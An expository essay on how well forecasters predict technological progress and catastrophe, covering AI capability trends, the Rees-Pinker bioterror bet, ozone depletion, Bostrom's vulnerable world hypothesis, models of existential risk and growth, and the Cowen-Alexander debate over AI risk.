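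Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts an 8.6 percent chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Across that question and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

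But the participants overestimated green technology, so forecasters do not always underestimate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was for machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected almost twice as much. The actual figure was about 10,000 tonnes. Expertise did not help much overall. The two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. However, many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such programs.

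AI has improved along a regular trend by one measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled repeatedly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were still advancing fast and becoming harder to measure.

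A forecaster who extends the curve has to choose how much of it to rely on. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of about 197 days for the whole record, but about 131 days for models released since 2023. After two years, or 730 days, a horizon that starts at one hour reaches

2^(730/197) ≈ 13 hours at the slower rate, and 2^(730/131) ≈ 48 hours at the faster one.

Both figures come from the same record, and the forecaster has to guess which pace will continue. The horizons are also less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, but that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

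Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would have left out much of what people want to know, because the trend comes mainly from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Everyday research is also harder for models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's agents had a 46 percent success rate in October 2026 on its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was double the rate in March, but it suggests a horizon of a few hours at most. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the trend lines greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work.

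Yet some effects came sooner than the people measuring the trend had expected. In November 2026 METR also reported that the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled, probably in large part because AI was now doing some of the research. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The team had better measurements of AI than almost anyone and could estimate how fast the time horizon was growing, but they had to wait to see how that growth would affect research.

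Older forecasts show the same gap. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey of past predictions, concludes that futurists have been fairly good at predicting what would become feasible but poor at foreseeing its long-term social consequences. This is only one reader's impression, but it fits the distinction between trends, which can be forecast, and content, which is unpredictable. The consequences matter most for the argument about danger.

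### A bet on a biological disaster

In his 2003 book, Rees gave a 50 percent chance that an act of bioterror or an accidental release would kill a million people by 2020, according to *Reasons to be cheerless* (Ahuja, 2018). He also offered a public wager on the website Long Bets, which Pinker accepted in 2017 with a stake of $400, to go to charity. Rees bet that an act of bioterror or a "bioerror", meaning an accident with effects like those of an attack, would cause "one million casualties in a single event" within a six-month period beginning before the end of 2020. Because the terms specify casualties, they do not require a million deaths.

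Pinker gave several reasons for betting against Rees. Very few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of those have the skill and discipline to engineer a germ. He also thought public debate encourages pessimism, because "pessimists are seen as serious and responsible, optimists as complacent and naive". Rees replied that good trends can make people overconfident, since rare and extreme events account for most of the danger.

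COVID-19 then proved far worse than the event Rees had described, but he had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depends on where the virus came from. Pinker wins if it passed to people from animals, and Rees wins if it escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which would make it a bioerror. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but both men thought that a leak remained possible and agreed to wait. That June, in their joint article *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, Rees (2021) said that the bet "may never be settled". In June 2025, a World Health Organization advisory group still could not rule out a leak and complained that China had not shared the necessary data.

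Settling the bet would give us only limited evidence about Rees's judgement. Forecasting researchers often score a prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way, so we would need many such forecasts to find out whether Rees's odds were too high. The bet also concerned a danger that he could describe years in advance, so neither result would be much evidence about dangers that nobody has thought of.

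### A famine that did not come and a harm that nobody forecast

The biologist Paul Ehrlich made a more confident prediction. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he wrote that the battle to feed humanity was lost and that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". According to EUISS's *What we got wrong*, he also expected American life expectancy to fall to 42 by 1980; it was about 74 that year. Famines killed millions of people in the following decades, but far fewer than he had predicted, and the world's population more than doubled.

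Ehrlich's mistake is a good example for those who argue that pessimists overlook remedies. The remedy in this case was foreseeable, because the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had already developed his high-yielding wheat, and farmers in India and Pakistan were planting it before Ehrlich's book came out. Ehrlich needed only to judge correctly how far an existing invention would spread. His prediction also assumed that people would go on much as before, but birth rates fell in most of the world.

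Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are an example for the other side. In the 1920s refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, and his colleagues found a substitute that was nonflammable and nontoxic. Midgley demonstrated both properties to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans and foam.

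In 1973, the scientist James Lovelock and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFCs had spread through the air over the Atlantic, and added that they posed "no conceivable hazard". The next year, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how CFCs destroy ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, but this also lets them last long enough to reach the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it.

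This was unawareness in the strict sense. Midgley could not have assigned a low probability to ozone loss, and more safety tests on refrigerators would not have helped, because nobody had the chemistry to describe it. In 1930, the year of Midgley's candle demonstration, Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how the ozone layer forms.

Even after Molina and Rowland's warning, the worst of the damage surprised atmospheric scientists, who had expected a slow loss of ozone over many decades. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had already fallen by about a third. The models had left out the reactions on polar cloud particles that caused the loss.

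Defenders of the opposing argument can fairly point out that scientists found the danger before it became a catastrophe, through research that nobody had commissioned for that purpose. But luck played a part. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed bromine compounds instead, and bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought the world would then have faced an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before anyone knew what was happening.

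### What the record leaves out

A hit rate covers only what somebody predicted. Albright could score the hundred innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list, but he could not lower their score for innovations they left out. The same holds for harms. A forecaster in 1930 who correctly listed ten dangers of refrigeration would have had a perfect score without mentioning damage to the ozone layer. The studies therefore measure how reliable predictions are, but provide almost no information about how much goes unpredicted.

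Famous examples are no substitute for a systematic record of forecasts. Muehlhauser observes that writers who think long-range forecasting is possible list a few prescient forecasts, and those who think it impossible list a few embarrassing ones. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" is well known because he was proved wrong so quickly. Physicists who correctly said that a scheme would not work are rarely remembered for it. Failed predictions of disaster are just as easy to collect, but some failed because people acted on the warnings. Pinker mentions the "Y2K bug", the fear that computers would break down on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong on the day, but programmers had spent years repairing the software, and opinions still differ on how much would have failed without the repairs.

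Predictions of human extinction can't have a meaningful track record, because nobody would survive to see one come true. Pinker says that predictions of doomsday have all proved false, but anyone alive to look back would find only failed predictions of extinction, whether the chance of extinction in the twentieth century had been one in a thousand or one in two. Predictions of lesser disasters, such as Rees's fifty-fifty odds of a serious setback to civilization, can be checked because there would be survivors.

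The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to avoid the problem by asking whether accurate short-term forecasters hold particular views about long-term risks. If the best forecasters had all been pessimists, that would have been some reason to worry, but the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and estimates of the risks by 2100. The next large group of questions falls due in 2030.

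## Whether continued invention must end in disaster

One can argue that an invention will eventually ruin us without knowing which one. If each new invention carries a small chance of disaster, and people never stop inventing, the small chances add up. Bostrom has given the best-known version of this argument, although he does not claim its conclusion is true.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial. Others are shades of gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. Nobody can put a ball back in the urn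 either, because inventions cannot be un-invented.

He illustrates a black ball by changing one fact about Szilard's chain reaction. Suppose anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard realizes this and wants to keep it secret, but he can only persuade other physicists to stop publishing by telling them why, which spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, the dismissed physicists will wonder what the danger is, and some will work it out. The police can confiscate batteries and window panes, but not all of them. Sooner or later extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens will destroy many cities.

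In fact, a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The energy itself is cheap; Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the electricity equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000. Nobody in 1933 knew how hard the materials would be to make, so physicists did not choose a safe line of research over a dangerous one. To that extent, Bostrom is right about luck, whether or not the urn contains a black ball.

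According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. A world in this condition, like ours, has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

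Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. In a world of eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000, and in the story of the glass and the battery a few hundred would be enough to cause disaster.

An invention could also be a black ball without arming everybody. It might give a great power a strong reason to strike first, for instance by making it easy to track the submarines that carry the other side's missiles. It might give billions of people an incentive to do something that is slightly harmful each time but ruinous in total, as burning coal and oil would be if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Or it might do harm that nobody foresees or wants, as a physics experiment would if it destroyed the planet.

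Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918 together killed less than half that share of humanity. A civilization could still recover from such an event, so the hypothesis is weaker than the claim that some invention will bring an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom describes as a separate version.

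Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, saying only that it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, "to be at all confident" that it is false. He also denies that it implies doom, because people might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time. He thinks that only much stronger policing and global governance would protect them against black balls in general. As an illustration, he imagines everyone on Earth wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which he estimates would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of the world's output. He chose the Orwellian name deliberately, and he does not claim that such a system would be desirable all things considered.

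The urn metaphor makes the hypothesis look more likely than it should. Bostrom writes that if there is a black ball and research continues, people will eventually draw it. That is true of a small urn, but Nielsen notes that matter and information can be arranged in so many ways that people will never discover most possible technologies. A black ball could therefore stay in the urn forever. The exact version of the hypothesis avoids this difficulty by stating that people will acquire the dangerous capabilities, but its supporters then have to give a reason to expect this, and the urn metaphor does not provide one.

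### The arithmetic of repeated draws

Suppose each invention has the same chance *p* of destroying civilization. The chance of surviving one invention is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of surviving a thousand inventions is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37, or 37 percent.

If each invention independently has a one in a thousand chance of causing disaster, the chance of survival is 37 percent after a thousand inventions and below 1 percent after five thousand. A smaller risk only delays this result. If the risk is one in a million, the chance of survival falls to 37 percent after a million inventions and keeps falling towards zero.

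The result is very different if the chance shrinks. Suppose it starts at one in a thousand and falls by 1 percent with each invention, to 0.00099, then 0.00098 and so on. However long the series continues, the chances never add up to more than

0.001 + 0.00099 + 0.00098 + … = 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

When the separate chances of disaster are small, the probability of avoiding disaster altogether is approximately e^(−*total*), where *total* is the sum of those chances. Here *total* is 0.1, so the probability is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent, even over an unlimited run of inventions.

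In general, let *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on be the chance that each successive invention destroys a civilization that has survived the earlier ones. Survival over an unlimited run is possible only if these chances have a finite sum. The inventions need not be independent, because each chance is already conditional on having survived the earlier ones.

Even if each invention is less likely than the last to cause disaster, the risk may fall too slowly to prevent disaster in the long run. Suppose the chances of disaster from successive inventions are 1/1001, 1/1002, 1/1003 and so on. These chances approach zero, but the probability of surviving *n* inventions is 1000/(1000 + *n*), which is a half after a thousand inventions, a tenth after nine thousand, and zero in the limit. Optimists therefore have to argue that invention is getting safer fast enough to keep the probability of survival from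 approaching zero.

A finite sum does not guarantee good odds either. If the chances add up to 3, the probability of survival is about 5 percent.

### Whether knowledge removes black balls

Deutsch's objection to Bostrom is that *p* is not constant. He told Walker that drawing a white ball reduces the number of black ones, because people become more resilient as they learn more. He thinks this is especially true of fundamental knowledge, which can protect people against dangers they do not yet know about. For example, a doctor who knows from germ theory that microbes cause infections can isolate patients and boil water during an epidemic of a new disease. A treatment for one disease gives much less protection against new ones.

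If each white ball disarmed 1 percent of the remaining black ones, the second calculation above would apply, and the chance of survival would be about 90 percent. If white balls disarmed fewer and fewer, the third might apply, where the chance of survival falls to zero. Deutsch does not say which is closer to the truth, and he would not try, since he denies that such probabilities exist. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Horgan quotes Deutsch's view that "All evils are due to lack of knowledge". If that is right, a defence against any black ball is possible.

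Bostrom accepts part of the objection. He admits that the urn is a limited metaphor, and he describes vulnerabilities as opening when people make a dangerous discovery and closing when they find an affordable protection. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this idea to argue for rapid progress. It argues that most dangerous inventions have several possible antidotes. For example, cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could all counter an engineered disease without constant surveillance of everyone.

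Even if every danger has an antidote, the order in which they arrive matters. If inventions come in random order and each black ball has exactly one antidote, the antidote comes first half the time. With ten black balls, the chance that all ten antidotes come first is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. The essay suggests that people can improve these odds by drawing several balls at once. If the urn holds only one black ball and its antidote, drawing both together is safe. But in an urn of a hundred balls, drawing two at a time raises the chance that a given antidote arrives no later than its danger from 50 percent to only about 50.5 percent.

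Rapid progress is more useful for shortening the time between a dangerous invention and its antidote. Suppose the invention is due in twenty years and the antidote in thirty, with a 5 percent chance of disaster in each year between them. The chance of surviving those ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. If all research goes twice as fast, the invention arrives in ten years and the antidote in fifteen, and the chance of surviving the five years between them is about 77 percent. This works only if a civilization can survive for a while after the dangerous invention arrives, and if an antidote is possible.

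### Knowledge as a guide to destruction

Nielsen, a physicist by training, worries that knowledge also helps people to find black balls. He discusses ice-nine, the imaginary form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any ordinary water it touches. Nielsen does not think that ice-nine is likely to exist, but he disputes a simple argument that it is impossible. According to that argument, if ice-nine formed easily, some would have formed by chance during the Earth's history and frozen the oceans. Nielsen answers that water molecules moving at random have tried only a minute fraction of their possible arrangements, and that someone who understood water deeply would not search at random. He points out that dangerous weapons, such as the atomic bomb, generally come from understanding and not from accidents.

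Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, thinly coated with magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. If somebody made a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, the sand might catch fire and burn across the planet. (He has made only rough checks of the chemistry.) The inhabitants would be safe only as long as they did not know how to start such a fire, so more research in chemistry would bring them closer to disaster.

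This directly challenges the claim that fundamental knowledge protects. The inhabitants would also learn from the same chemistry what to avoid, and that would be enough unless a few of them wanted to start the fire. Suppose each discovery disarms 1 percent of the remaining dangers but brings an equal number of new ones within reach. The chance of disaster then stays at one in a thousand for each invention, and the chance of surviving a thousand inventions is back to 37 percent.

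Nielsen proposes the friendly world hypothesis as a rough opposite to Bostrom's. Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if they remain in the semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen took something like this for granted for most of his life, but he now thinks that a century of physics and biology should make people seriously consider that it is wrong. He acknowledges that the two hypotheses are not exact opposites, and other positions lie between them. Both could even be true. If some invention made it almost certain that a fifth of humanity would die, but none ever made the end of civilization likely, the world would be vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and friendly by Nielsen's.

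Deutsch grants that a small number of people could work on destroying civilization, but says that far more could work on countermeasures. This would favour the defenders if attack and defence were equally hard, but Bostrom doubts that they always are. Some protective technologies may be much harder to develop than the weapons they protect against, and an attacker may keep the advantage even after people have discovered everything useful. Nuclear weapons may be an example, since more than eighty years after Hiroshima, no country can stop a large nuclear attack once the missiles are in the air.

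In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) calls simple and cheap methods of causing catastrophic harm "recipes for ruin". Whether something is a recipe for ruin usually depends on circumstances. A germ that would kill one population may be harmless to an immune one, and long-range missiles would be less dangerous if people had built an effective missile shield first. But he thinks there may also be "dominant" recipes, which are extremely difficult to defend against no matter what else people have invented. An easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be one, though he finds this example implausible. He takes more seriously the possibility of tiny machines that copy themselves until they overrun everything else.

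Deutsch's view rules out dominant recipes, except perhaps where the laws of physics forbid a defence. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* similarly assumes that a civilization with every possible technology would be safe. Nielsen expects people to find recipes for ruin if research continues under present institutions, but admits he is relying on a scientist's intuition about how much of nature remains undiscovered. Nobody has shown whether every danger has a defence.

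The defenders may also have very little time. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result in a scientific journal and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use it to kill millions of people. He thinks the warning could be as short as hours or days, which is too short to develop a defence, so people would have to rely on defences they had already built.

### What survivors can learn from history

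Deutsch also appeals to history. Several other human species knew enough to make campfires, and all of them are extinct. Nearly every past civilization has perished, and he believes a little more knowledge, such as of hygiene or irrigation, would have saved them. He says no civilization has ever perished from creating too much scientific knowledge. He concludes that if we have to treat invention as drawing from an urn, history gives us reason to draw faster.

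Bostrom largely agrees about the historical record. As far as he can tell, no human civilization has destroyed itself with its own inventions, although he mentions the people of Easter Island, who on one account cut down their forests, after which their society collapsed. He also says that European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the peoples of the Americas. Deutsch could reply that those peoples lacked the knowledge to defend themselves. Both descriptions fit, so the example does not settle whether knowledge endangers people or protects them.

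The more serious difficulty is that hardly any of these civilizations could have destroyed themselves with science. The Romans, for example, had no weapon capable of it. The relevant record covers one global civilization for less than a century, so Rees treats our survival so far as weak evidence of safety.

Survivor bias makes this short record harder to interpret, just as it makes the track record of extinction forecasts unreliable. If the Romans had destroyed themselves, the Persians could have written about it and archaeologists could have dug up the remains, but a global civilization has no outsiders to record its end. Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their survival when they could not have observed anything else.

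Devastation in Bostrom's sense could leave most of humanity alive to observe it, so the fact that no invention has yet done that much damage is evidence that such inventions are not common. The evidence is not very strong, however. By the formula above, a civilization would get through a thousand inventions unharmed 37 percent of the time even if one in every thousand were this destructive.

Near misses are more informative, since people survive to report them. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom also cites a 2013 estimate, based on a list of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the danger was always very low.

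A mistake in 1954 is a closer example of the problem of unforeseen discoveries. American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, and 8 million at most. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set the atmosphere alight. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

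Survivor bias does not affect the other half of Deutsch's argument. We know about civilizations that perished from plague or drought because others survived to study them, and they are evidence that ignorance can be fatal. They also show that a civilization that stops learning remains exposed to the dangers it already faces.

### A model in which faster growth lowers risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) turn this last point into an economic model that counts years instead of inventions. Each year has a hazard rate, which is the chance of an existential catastrophe that people bring on themselves. If *X* is the sum of the hazard rates over all future years, the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe for ever is e^(−*X*). As with repeated draws, this probability is above zero only if the sum is finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero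 over time.

The main result assumes that the hazard comes from the technologies a civilization has, not from inventing new ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Suppose a civilization must pass through a dangerous stage to reach safety, and the stage lasts a hundred years with a hazard of 0.5 percent a year. The hazards add up to 0.5, so the chance of getting through is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. If the civilization develops twice as fast, the stage lasts fifty years and the chance rises to 78 percent. If it stops halfway, it faces the same 0.5 percent every year forever, and disaster eventually becomes certain. Going back to an earlier level of technology would not help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century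 again.

None of this gives a reason to expect safety in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner base that expectation on rising wealth. As people get richer, each extra bit of spending adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to give up more for safety. Environmental economists have used similar reasoning to explain why pollution may rise and then fall as a country develops, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. In the model, existential risk follows the same curve when a planner balances consumption against safety, provided the value of extra consumption diminishes quickly enough and spending on safety can outpace the new dangers.

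With one set of illustrative numbers, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines, and the probability of long-run survival is about 65 percent. If technology suddenly leapt ahead by ten years, that probability would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, a small benefit even in this favourable case.

The result is less clear for Bostrom's urn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the term "transition risk" for the danger of drawing a ball, because it comes from the discovery itself. In their model, the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to some power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time it takes to make the same discoveries, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, each discovery is equally dangerous at either speed, and the total does not change. If ζ is 2, perhaps because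 hurried researchers take less care, the total doubles. If ζ is 0.5, it falls by about 29 percent.

A good safety policy makes faster research more likely to help, especially when one precaution covers many experiments. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases protects against outbreaks from any number of laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

If all the danger came from new inventions, the safest course would be to stop inventing. A reader made this objection in a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025). The reader would expect the hazard to drop close to zero if growth halted for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. In the later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that some risky technologies already exist. The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy*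 (2026), quotes a passage from this version stating that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is above zero as long as there is any state risk at all. 2PM concludes that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe".

That is correct only if the freeze is permanent, and even then the disaster may be a very long time coming. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the average wait is a thousand years. A ten-year pause would carry a risk of about 1 percent, which might be worth accepting if people spent the decade building a defence against something worse.

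The model also assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth is fatal because defences do not speed up with it. Defences improve on their own timetable, so that the danger from a given level of technology shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)² after *t* years. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^0.5, the hazard shrinks fast enough for its total over time to be finite, and the civilization may survive. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^1.5, the hazard still shrinks every year, but its total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

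Bad policy can have the same effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments' response to existential risk is far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth in their model makes people safer largely by leading them sooner to accept strict regulation.

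## What probability to give to dangers nobody has foreseen

A civilization's chance of surviving a long run of inventions depends on how likely each one is to destroy it, and nobody has measured that. Some authors offer estimates anyway. They even cover dangers nobody has foreseen, by giving a credence to the catch-all, the hypothesis that something not on their list will cause the catastrophe.

### Estimates of "something unforeseen"

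In his 2002 survey of existential risks, Bostrom sorted disasters into four groups and included "something unforeseen" in each. He thought it foolish to be confident that people had already imagined every significant risk. He listed the dangers in each group in rough order of probability. Among the sudden disasters, he ranked the unforeseen below engineered germs and badly programmed superintelligence, but above natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming. He didn't give unforeseen dangers a separate probability, but he thought it would be misguided to put the overall probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent.

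Ord was more specific in his book *The Precipice* (2020), where he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, discusses how he divides this up. He assigns about one in ten to AI and one in thirty to human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen. Nuclear war and climate change get about one in a thousand each, so he thinks the unforeseen is some 33 times as dangerous as either. (A separate one in fifty covers "other" human-made dangers that people have already thought of, such as nanotechnology and a permanent dystopia.)

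Someone could arrive at one in thirty by supposing that there is a one in three chance of people stumbling on a serious new danger this century, and a one in ten chance that it then ends in catastrophe:

1/3 × 1/10 = 1/30.

Some evidence supports the first of these numbers. Bayesian Investor's *The Precipice* (2020), a review of the book of that name, says the book's most disturbing news is that people are still discovering new existential risks as fast as ever. This suggests that many remain undiscovered, just as a moth trap that still catches unfamiliar species every night suggests that there are many more in the wood. History also suggests giving some probability to dangers nobody has thought of, since most of the human-made danger of the twentieth century came from nuclear weapons, which nobody could have foreseen in 1900.

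But unlike the naturalist, who has real moths in her trap, researchers have never observed an existential catastrophe. They have discovered ways in which one might happen, and we can infer little from the length of that list about how probable any item on it is. Many more people are also looking for such dangers than in 1950, so a steady rate of discovery could mean that each researcher is finding fewer. The evidence is a good reason to think that the list is incomplete, but it does not help us choose between giving unforeseen dangers a probability of one in thirty and one in three hundred.

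Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so the probability for unforeseen dangers could be anywhere from one in ten to one in ninety. The forum post finds even this range surprisingly narrow, and suggests that even after years of research, people may remain unsure of the probability's order of magnitude.

Deutsch rejects such numbers because, as he told Walker, he thinks a probability describes a physical process, such as shuffling a pack of cards, and not the state of mind of someone thinking about the cards. In his view, we can use a probability only if we can explain why the process produces the frequencies it does. The catch-all meets this standard least well, since nobody can explain how a danger works before anyone has thought of it. Deutsch agrees with many of Ord's arguments and proposals, but thinks the numbers obscure them.

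Yet Deutsch recommends preparing for a danger whose probability he says nobody can know. In the same interview he said that people should at least learn how to build a fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships, in case a comet approaches from an unexpected direction. He can explain why such a comet would be deadly and why ships would help, but a government cannot work out from that explanation whether to spend a million pounds on the ships or a trillion, or whether vaccines deserve the money more. Whoever sets the budget is acting on a rough credence. Deutsch may dislike writing it down, but others can criticise a written number more easily, and a follower of Popper should count that in its favour.

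### Radical agnosticism and the alien starship

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen drew a reassuring conclusion from the unpredictability of technology. Nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of fossil fuels, wrote Cowen (2023), had any real idea of the changes they would bring, and nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He therefore declined to argue with forecasters of AI catastrophe on their own terms. He recommended a "radical agnosticism" on which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", and described existential risk from AI as a distant possibility like every other future. He still supported work on making AI safe, and had funded some of it. (He also thought that people find destruction easier to imagine than continued order, and that no safe status quo was on offer.)

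Scott Alexander replied within days on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. "MR" is Marginal Revolution, the blog where Cowen's essay first appeared. Alexander describes the fallacy as saying that a situation is so uncertain that nobody can predict anything about it, and concluding that it will be fine. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 percent, so he too thought that people would probably survive, but he objected to inferring safety from uncertainty. He could not tell exactly how Cowen made that inference, so he considered three possibilities and tested them on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth.

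Cowen might have meant that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so we should assume this low base rate until someone gives us a strong argument against it. Alexander replies that we have no base rate for alien starships, because none has come before, and too many for AI. One person can argue that none of the hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, so the rate is about zero. Another can argue that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, so the rate is about 100 percent. Alexander's friends call this "reference class tennis". A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a frequency, and each side answers the other's class with one that better suits its argument.

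The fossil record is less clear than Alexander's example requires, since some of those early species probably evolved into their successors rather than being wiped out by them. But he needs only the general point, which is sound. AI is an invention, and it may also become a more intelligent competitor. Counting cases cannot show which resemblance matters, so people have to argue about AI itself.

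Choosing which past cases to compare is a little easier for an invention nobody has thought of, because all we know about it is that it will be an invention. But a forecaster still has to decide whether to count every major invention since farming or only those since 1945, when people first had weapons that could destroy cities in seconds. A clean record over a hundred cases also doesn't rule out a serious risk. If every major invention had carried a 3 percent chance of killing everyone, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance (0.97^100) of surviving all hundred.

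Cowen may also mean that extinction is only one of very many possible futures. Alexander suggests that when the starship arrives, the aliens might want to share their technology, study us, convert us to their religion, or buy uranium and leave, or they might be long dead. Counting such outcomes doesn't give the probability of extinction, because nothing makes them equally likely or equally specific. If it did, a list of a hundred outcomes that included extinction once would put its chance at 1 percent, and Alexander could halve that by thinking of a hundred more. He could just as easily raise it by splitting "the aliens kill everyone" into dozens of methods.

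Cowen may well be right that every specific scenario is unlikely, but that does not make catastrophe unlikely. Suppose AI could destroy civilization in two hundred mutually exclusive ways, each with a one in a thousand chance of happening. Each is a distant possibility, but the chance that one of them happens is 20 percent. The same reasoning applies to unforeseen inventions, and to good outcomes as well as bad ones.

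Finally, Cowen might have been assuming that people should treat a danger as nonexistent until someone proves it is real. Alexander compares this with the early weeks of COVID-19, when some doctors searched the literature, found no study of whether the virus spread between people, and told the public there was no evidence that it did, although there was also no evidence that it didn't. Alexander says people have to make a best guess when nobody can prove anything.

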